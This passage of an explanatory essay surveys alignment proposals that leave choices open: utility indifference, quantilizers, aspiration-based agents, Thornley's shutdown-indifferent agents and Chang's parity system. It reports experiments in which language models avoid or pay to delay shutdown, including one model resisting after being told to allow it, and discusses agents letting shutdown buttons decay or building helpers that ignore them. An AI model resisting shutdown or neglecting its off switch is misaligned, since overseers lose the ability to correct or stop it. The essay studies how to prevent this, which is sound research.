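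Thorstad's other main objection is that rearranging an agent's values tells us little about the values it has. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values of those two outcomes would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more arrangements in which he commits a crime. None of this makes him likely to commit one, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. He also cites the philosopher Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

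Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He finds "an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks it may have little predictive value, because one can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. The claim is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

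Thorstad's objection is persuasive against treating the share of reward functions as a probability, but it is weaker for the parts of a target that nobody specified. Suppose an agent earns the same reward for finishing a task whether it then shuts down or carries on in one of 999 ways, and training has accidentally left it with slight preferences among these final states, which break the tie. If those preferences are random, they favor shutdown only one time in a thousand, so the agent would probably carry on even though nobody designed it to. If training also discouraged pointless activity, the preferences wouldn't be random and could favor shutdown instead.

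### An agent that is indifferent to its off switch

Designers have also tried to create a tie on purpose, so that an agent has no reason to resist shutdown. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person guarding against an AI's defection by keeping a finger on a detonator. An AI with its own goals would have a reason to take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent, so that it would gain nothing by interfering.

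Suppose a factory agent expects a utility of 100 if it keeps working and 0 if someone presses its shutdown button. The designer adds a compensation of 100 that the agent receives only if someone presses the button. In general, the compensation is

expected utility without a press − expected utility with a press, before compensation.

Both cases are now worth 100. The agent gains nothing by preventing the press, and nothing by causing it.

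Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) found in *Corrigibility* that such an agent also has no reason to keep the button working. If checking the wiring lowers its utility by 0.01, the agent gets 99.99 by checking and 100 by not checking, so it lets the wiring decay. If cutting the wire lowers its utility by 0.01, it leaves the wire alone. Whether people can switch the agent off therefore depends on tiny differences in utility.

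The premise that tied options differ in ways that matter is clearly true in this case. The agent ranks a working shutdown button and a broken one equally, but the difference matters a great deal to everyone else. The designer removed the agent's incentive to resist shutdown without giving it an incentive to keep the button working.

One response is to break the tie by making the unsafe option worse for the agent. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) examines an agent that makes cars and can press or disable its own button. The paper reports that a small loss of car production is enough to suppress both actions, and recommends building the agent and button so that tampering takes substantial resources. This discourages the agent from sabotaging the button but not from neglecting it, because repairing a button that breaks by itself also takes resources away from making cars.

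How the compensation is calculated also affects whether the agent avoids the button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a version that gives the agent the reward it would expect from the point where it reaches the button onward. Suppose the route past the button leads to a reward of 10 and a detour leads to 9.9. The agent passes the button and lets people shut it down. If the detour led to 10.1, the agent would avoid the button. The paper suggests instead giving the agent the reward it would expect if it avoided shutdown, which would make the two routes equal.

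*Human Control* (2023) proves that indifference can ensure obedience under certain conditions. The person must remain vigilant and able to shut down the agent and any other agents it creates, and caution must not make the agent do worse by its own objective. But an indifferent agent has no reason to prepare for an instruction to stop, so it has no incentive to provide much of what the proof assumes, and without such conditions it may build helpers that ignore the shutdown button.

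How serious this is depends on what designers want from the agent. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) contrasts two lists of requirements. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that repairs broken safety measures and preserves people's ability to correct it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks only that the agent shut down when someone presses the button and not try to prevent or cause the press. Indifference comes closer to meeting Thornley's list. The 2026 paper drops the ban on causing a press, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to stop it. An indifferent agent would have no reason to warn them.

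Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes it as an open problem to design an agent that preserves its button but neither prevents nor causes a press. The obvious fix is to give the agent a small bonus for keeping the button working. A bonus of 0.02 would outweigh maintenance that lowers utility by 0.01 but not maintenance that lowers it by 0.03. A very large bonus would give the agent a reason to sacrifice much of its other utility to guard the button, perhaps even against engineers who wanted to replace it. Thornley's proposal relies on incomplete preferences, which small losses and bonuses don't necessarily override.

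### Optimal plans that fail together

In the cases so far, ties cause harm because the target omits something. When several agents must coordinate, a tie can cause harm even if the target is complete and the tied options are exactly equal.

Suppose two delivery robots from different companies meet in a narrow corridor. Each can keep to its left or its right. They pass safely if they make the same choice and block each other if they don't. The table gives the payoff that both robots receive.

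| | Second robot keeps left | Second robot keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| First robot keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| First robot keeps right | 0 | 1 |

There are two optimal joint plans. If one company trained its robot to keep left and the other trained its robot to keep right, each robot follows its part of an optimal plan, but both get 0. A coin toss gave Alice and Bob equal treatment, but the robots have to choose the same side, and if they toss separate coins, they block each other half the time.

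Agents that learn by playing with copies of themselves often settle on a convention by accident, and another training run can settle on a different one, so agents from separate runs may fail to coordinate. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) studies agents that must work with an unfamiliar partner without practicing together first. In its lever game, two players each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Players who choose at random among the nine best levers match one time in nine, for an average reward of about 0.11. They do better by both choosing the tenth lever, which gives them 0.9 every time, because it is the only lever with that reward and they can't confuse it with another.

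The paper's method, other-play, trains an agent to find this answer. During training, it randomly relabels whatever is interchangeable in the game, so the same label may refer to a different lever for each partner. A convention based on arbitrary labels earns little reward, while a plan based on real differences, such as a lever's lower payoff, still works. The researchers also tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players have limited information.

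Other-play can itself have several incompatible optima. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) demonstrates this with a game in which two players choose between two equal levers, see what happened, and choose again. If they matched the first time, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Relabeling the levers doesn't distinguish these plans, so both are optimal under other-play. If the players choose at random after a mismatch, two repeaters or two switchers match 1.25 times per game on average. A repeater and a switcher average only 0.75 matches, fewer than the 1 match they would average by choosing at random in both rounds.

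The paper proves that other-play is not optimal in this game unless training always settles on compatible plans. A shared rule such as "always repeat" would be enough, but agents designed to work with strangers can't assume that their partners already have the same rule.

Researchers are still working on this problem. According to *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), training with an unusually large entropy bonus has produced the best results in Hanabi between agents from different training runs, because it discourages arbitrary conventions. The paper's own method gives agents a signal from their situation, based on what both are paying attention to. For example, if two players have just watched a light flash above the same lever, the levers are no longer interchangeable. The players still need to interpret the flash as a reason to choose that lever rather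 than avoid it.

Human drivers solve the corridor problem with a law. Driving on the left is no better than driving on the right, so a legislature could pick a side by tossing a coin, as long as it tossed once and told everyone the result.

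## Targets that leave choices open on purpose

Some researchers want alignment targets to rule out bad behavior without ranking everything else, much as traffic law sets which side of the road people drive on but not where they go. Their proposals differ in which choices they leave open and in how those choices are then made.

### Accepting a set of policies

The most direct way to leave choices open is to list the acceptable policies. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that for some lists, no Markov reward function makes every policy on the list optimal and every other policy worse. Markov rewards, the standard kind in reinforcement learning, depend only on the current state, the action and the next state.

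The main counterexample is an "exclusive or", in which the agent chooses between the same two actions in two states and must choose a different one in each. Suppose a family wants to travel to Edinburgh and back, taking the train one way and the coach the other, in either order. Let T₁ and C₁ be the rewards for taking the train and the coach on the way out, and T₂ and C₂ the rewards on the way back.

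| Trip | Value | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Train, then coach | T₁ + C₂ | Yes |
| Coach, then train | C₁ + T₂ | Yes |
| Train both ways | T₁ + T₂ | No |
| Coach both ways | C₁ + C₂ | No |

The values of the two acceptable trips add up to T₁ + T₂ + C₁ + C₂, and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable trips have the highest value, v, the values of the unacceptable trips must also add up to 2v. Neither can be worth more than v, so each is worth v, and all four trips are optimal.

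The designer could avoid this by including the outbound journey in the state on the way back, so that the reward for returning by coach depends on how the family travelled out. But distinguishing states by their history gives the agent many more states to learn about.

Abel and colleagues also consider a looser requirement, under which acceptable policies can differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. No reward can meet this requirement for the round trip, because the two acceptable trips have the same combined value as the two unacceptable ones, so they can't both be worth more than either of those. A reward can meet it if the family objects only to taking the coach both ways. A reward of 1 for each train journey and 0 for each coach journey gives the three acceptable trips values of 2, 1 and 1, and the unacceptable one a value of 0.

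Inexpressible lists aren't rare. The researchers drew random lists for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the lists had no suitable reward function. Lists whose policies differed more were less likely to have one. Their algorithm efficiently finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists, but the designer has to know the environment. A list may be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward function works in both.

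Using several rewards at once removes most of the difficulty. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that a reward with several dimensions can characterize any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. For the round trip, one score could count train journeys and another coach journeys, and the rule could require at least one of each. This rule works only if policies are deterministic, because an agent that tossed a coin before each journey would also average one of each, but half its round trips would use the same transport both ways.

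A more practical objection is that nobody could write the list. An agent with four actions in each of 100 states has about 10^60 deterministic policies. A designer would have to describe the acceptable ones with a general rule, and judges can disagree about what such a rule allows, as the tests of written specifications showed. The list also doesn't specify which acceptable policy the agent should follow, so that depends on training.

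### Good enough, and the top one percent

Under the looser requirement, an agent that maximizes reward always takes the train both ways, because that trip scores 2, even though the family also accepts two others. A satisficer accepts any option whose score reaches a threshold, here 1, so it would treat all three trips alike.

A threshold excludes low-scoring plans but not extreme ones. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 accepts both of the parcel agent's plans, including the one that seizes other people's computers. If it considers simple plans first, it will probably just deliver the parcel, but if it relies on a powerful planner that returns the highest-scoring plan, it will behave exactly like a maximizer.

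Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different design called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem quantilizers address with a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which gives the probability of each plan under some fairly safe pattern of behavior, such as a human trader's. It ranks the plans by score, keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to a fraction q, and picks one of these at random in proportion to their base probabilities.

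If q is 0.01, the plans it keeps have a total base probability of 1 percent. The quantilizer therefore makes each of them 100 times as likely and never uses the others. For any harm, whether or not the designer has thought of it,

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ expected harm from the base distribution / q.

Suppose a human trader has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing a plan that crashes the market. The quantilizer's chance is at most one in 10,000, even if every such plan is among the top 1 percent. If one of these plans had the highest score, a maximizer would be certain to choose it.

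The bound applies to a single draw. An agent that drew again for each of 10,000 separate trades could have about a 63 percent chance of causing at least one crash, compared with 1 percent for the human. The increase in risk can be larger for plans with several steps. If a disaster requires three unusual steps, each with a base probability of one in 1,000, the human has a one in a billion chance of taking all three. An agent that quantilizes every step could take each with probability 0.1, and so all three with probability one in 1,000. Drawing one plan for the whole task restores the original bound, but then only the task as a whole has to be in the top 1 percent, so the agent may perform many steps no better than a human would.

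The quantilizer's safety also limits its usefulness. If a human would find an excellent new strategy only once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds it at most once in 10 million attempts.

The base distribution is a safeguard, but it also determines how often the quantilizer picks each of the top-ranked plans. If a late train and a coach are the only plans in the top 1 percent, and people book the train four times as often as the coach, the quantilizer will too. The reference model has the same role when training penalizes departures from it. A base distribution that gave equal probability to every possible sequence of keystrokes would still satisfy the bound, but there would be no reason to think its behavior was safe to begin with.

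### Aiming for an amount

An aspiration-based agent tries to achieve a set amount of something, called its aspiration, rather than as much as possible. Suppose a factory wants 100 cars. If one plan makes 80 and another makes 120, choosing between them with equal odds gives an average of 100. In a longer task, the agent estimates the lowest and highest average totals it could still reach after each action. It then chooses the probability of each action, and an aspiration for each situation that might follow, so that the overall average stays at 100. It can do this whenever 100 lies between the lowest and highest average totals it could reach at the start.

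Usually, many policies meet an aspiration such as making 100 cars on average, and some of them are bad. A policy with a 1 percent chance of making 10,000 cars and a 99 percent chance of making none would also average 100. The designer can therefore choose among the policies using safety criteria, such as predictable results, low use of resources and few side effects. A plan that makes either 95 or 105 cars would then be better than one that makes either 80 or 120.

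However, these criteria can become a new target for the agent to maximize. An agent that makes production as predictable as possible might take control of its suppliers to prevent late deliveries. The designer could reduce this risk by applying the criteria gently, for example by making the agent more likely to choose safer plans without always choosing the safest. This still would not protect against harms that none of the criteria measure.

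### No preference about when to stop

Elliott Thornley's solution to the shutdown problem leaves open a different choice, the one between earlier and later shutdown. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until someone shuts the agent down. Such an agent might prefer making ten cars in one day to making nine, but it would have no preference between making ten cars in one day and making a thousand in two.

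Under Thornley's behavioral definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each. He therefore wants the agent to choose at random between trajectory lengths and then do the best it can for the length it picks. Its preferences are incomplete, because no improvement to the longer trajectory, however large, makes the agent favor it. By contrast, a utility-indifferent agent starts to favor one option as soon as the other becomes slightly worse.

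Choosing at random might seem to mean that the agent resists shutdown half the time. Thornley's answer is that an agent in the real world can rarely choose how long it will run. Its actions only change the probabilities. He proves that his condition, together with several others, implies that the agent won't pay to shift probability between lengths. An example from the later experiments shows what this means:

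| | Leave shutdown alone | Write a script to delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 65% | 25% |
| Score if shutdown is early | 3 | 1 |
| Score if shutdown is late | 9 | 7 |
| Expected score | 5.1 | 5.5 |

An agent that maximizes its expected score writes the script. Thornley's agent compares the scores for each length separately, finds that the script lowers both, and doesn't interfere with shutdown. This reasoning works only if resisting shutdown lowers these scores. If the script left them unchanged, the condition would permit the agent either to write it or not, so *The Shutdown Problem*, an earlier statement of the proposal, recommends ensuring that interference always lowers them.

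### What the training experiments found

The training method is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). An agent performs the same task many times, and each earlier attempt of the same length reduces the reward for the current one. The agent therefore does best by varying the length, but it can't remember its earlier attempts, so it can vary the length only by choosing at random. The method also divides each score by the best possible score for that length, so the best short attempt and the best long attempt receive the same reward before any reduction for repeated lengths.

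*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al.) reported the first tests, in which simple agents trained to move around grids learned both to vary the length of their runs and to perform well at each length. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to neural-network agents and language models. In grids they had not seen, the neural-network agents collected 74 percent of the coin value available for the length they chose, compared with 64 to 67 percent for agents trained with an ordinary reward.

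The first language-model results depended partly on the order in which the prompts listed the options. In October 2026 the researchers replaced them with new experiments on four models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. According to the updated *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the models learned to vary the length in kinds of tasks absent from training, and still nearly always chose the better work for each length. The researchers then gave them choices like the one about the script, also a kind absent from training. The table shows how often the models paid to delay shutdown. In the small-gain test, doing so raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

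| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, DReST | Small gain, ordinary reward | Small gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The training had an effect, and random answering doesn't fully explain it. Random answering would push the rates towards 50 percent, but two models fell below that in the small-gain test. All four still took the action at least 94 percent of the time when it improved the score for some length and worsened it for none. But in the main test, every model still gave up some score to delay shutdown in about two-thirds of its answers or more, and Thornley's condition requires that they never do this. The models were also much smaller than the leading ones, and they only stated a decision about an imagined task.

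*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that the proposal sacrifices too much performance. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in two steps, or press a button that gives it three more steps and lets it collect two coins. Thornley's agent presses the button half the time, and would still press it only half the time if the extra steps were worth a million coins. It scores as fully useful in the experiments because they compare it only with agents that run for the same length of time.

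Thornley accepts some loss because he intends the condition as a safeguard for agents whose other training has failed. Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how strongly agents would otherwise resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* discusses a test in which Schlatter and colleagues warned 13 models that asking for the next mathematics problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When instructed to allow shutdown, o3 avoided it in 2 percent of runs and GPT-5 in none, but Grok 4 still did so in 72 percent. In a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers, explaining how to comply ended the resistance in three leading models. Clear instructions may therefore prevent resistance with less loss than Thornley's condition, but only in models that follow them.

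### The money pump

A second objection is that incomplete preferences let other people exploit an agent. *Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, has an example about pizza. Someone prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. A trader could take advantage of this in three steps:

1. The person has a pepperoni pizza, and the trader offers an anchovy one in exchange. The person has no preference, so they may accept.
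2. The trader offers a mushroom pizza for the anchovy one. Again the person may accept.
3. The person now has a pizza they like less than the first one, and would pay to get the pepperoni back. The trader accepts the money and starts again.

Philosophers call this a money pump. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses such arguments to defend every axiom of expected utility theory. The worry for Thornley's proposal is that a capable agent would notice its losses and complete its preferences to prevent them, which would give it preferences about when people shut it down.

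The pizza owner's preferences allow the bad trades but don't require them. Thornley, who argued in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem shows capable agents must maximize expected utility, suggested a rule that agents never choose an option worse than one they turned down earlier. An owner who follows this rule after trading pepperoni for anchovy refuses the mushroom pizza, because it is worse than pepperoni, and loses nothing.

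That rule depends only on the past, so an agent following it can miss opportunities. Suppose the person has mushroom and could swap it for anchovy, then the anchovy for pepperoni. If they consider only the first swap, they may decline it and never get the pepperoni. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen proposes a rule under which an agent compares whole plans and rejects any plan that is worse than another available one. Petersen proves that this agent avoids sure losses and doesn't pass up sure gains, even under uncertainty.

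After giving up pepperoni, the person always refuses to trade anchovy for mushroom, just as if they preferred anchovy. A subtler worry is that such refusals might add up over a long life until the agent behaved as though its preferences were complete. Petersen replies that an agent that knows which choices lie ahead is only following a plan it picked freely, not gaining preferences. A mule that can't compare hay with water becomes predictable once it starts walking towards the hay, but it could equally well have walked towards the water. If unforeseen options appear, some preferences can effectively become complete, but Petersen proves a limit on how many.

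Gustafsson considers it irrational for preferences to depend on past choices. Thornley answers that an engineer only needs to know whether an agent can make a plan and keep to it, and an agent clearly can. The engineer would still have to train that ability, and the shutdown experiments didn't test for it.

### Choices that people should make

Thornley's agent settles the open choice at random, but Ruth Chang thinks people should settle some choices themselves. In the 2025 draft *Aligning AI with Human Values*, Chang argues that AI designers wrongly assume that if two options are comparable, either one is better or they are equal. A system built on that assumption can recommend the first option, recommend the second or toss a coin. Chang wants a fourth output, a message that the options are on a par and the choice is hard.

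In her example, a company uses a system to find the best candidate for a job. Arun is very productive but poor at problem-solving and teamwork. Bing is less productive but creative and an excellent colleague. The system reports that they are on a par, and the hiring committee discusses them. If the committee commits to productivity as a value of the firm, the system gives productivity just enough extra weight to put Arun ahead, without changing its earlier rankings. The committee can also "drift", choosing Arun without that commitment. The system then records the choice but still treats similar cases as hard.

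One version of the system that Chang and her collaborators are developing represents weights as ranges. For example, productivity could have any weight from 0.4 to 0.6, and teamwork would have the rest of the weight.

| Candidate | Productivity | Teamwork | Total at 0.4 | Total at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arun | 9 | 4 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Bing | 5 | 8 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Charlie | 7 | 6 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
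| Delicia | 6 | 7 | 6.6 | 6.4 |

The choice between Arun and Bing is hard because Bing wins when the weight on productivity is 0.4 and Arun wins when it is 0.6. Arun comes out ahead at any weight above 0.5, so if the committee commits to productivity, only those weights remain. Charlie beats Delicia at all of them, so the committee never has to discuss those two. If the committee had considered Charlie and Delicia first and committed to teamwork, the system would later have chosen Bing over Arun. Chang accepts this path dependence because she thinks people's values develop through the choices they face.

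Chang also argues that a machine can't make the commitment for people, even if it could predict perfectly what they would commit to. In her view, committing to something gives it value it didn't have before, and predicting the commitment does not. Someone who thinks hard choices result from vague words or missing evidence will reject that claim but could still use the system. Chang notes that the mathematics would probably allow several philosophical interpretations.

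Thornley credits Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who described people's preferential gaps, with the more general suggestion that a system could have preferences within a context but not between contexts. For example, a writing assistant could prefer a clear essay to a confusing one but have no preference about whether its user spends the evening writing or seeing friends.

Asking people about every hard choice would take a lot of time. If a system makes a million decisions a day, 1 percent of them are hard, and each takes a person five minutes, about 100 people would have to work on them full time. Some choices also can't wait for a person, such as whether a driverless car should brake or swerve. Chang replies that AI is unsuitable for areas full of hard choices, so the inefficiency may be an advantage. Her reply is persuasive for the decisions she has in mind, such as prison sentences and foster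 care, but less so for the many small choices a general assistant makes, such as which of two equally appealing restaurants to suggest.

The hiring example offers another reply, since a single commitment can settle many later cases. But this saves time because nobody looks at those cases. The committee that preferred Arun may not have wanted to choose between Charlie and Delicia, who differ much less, on productivity. A system could reduce that risk by asking again when the stakes are high and using a default or a random draw when they are low, though the designer would have to decide which stakes count as high.

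### Who makes the remaining choice?

The proposals would handle the family's late train and coach differently, even if the family considers both acceptable.

| Proposal | What decides between the train and the coach |
|---|---|
| Set of acceptable policies | Whatever influences training, such as the starting model and the optimizer |
| Satisficer | The order in which the agent considers plans |
| Quantilizer | A random draw, with odds from the base distribution |
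| Aspiration-based agent | The added safety criteria, and possibly a random draw |
| Thornley's agent | Its other preferences, because chance decides only between shutdown times |
| Chang's system | The family, if the system recognizes that the choice is hard |

A set of acceptable policies and a satisficer give the designer the least control, because neither includes a rule for choosing among the options it allows. They are safe only if all those options are safe. A quantilizer makes that rule explicit, so people can examine the base distribution before using it. An aspiration-based agent lets the designer choose among the options using criteria that improve safety, but the result then depends on those criteria. Thornley's agent is meant to let people decide when it stops, and the random choice in training is a way to prevent the agent from taking over that decision.

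Only Chang's proposal regularly returns the choice to the people it affects or their representatives, but the system still decides which choices they see. In the hiring example, that depends on the range of weights allowed for productivity. If the range were only 0.55 to 0.6, the system would choose Arun automatically, and nobody would learn that a slightly wider range would have made the choice hard.
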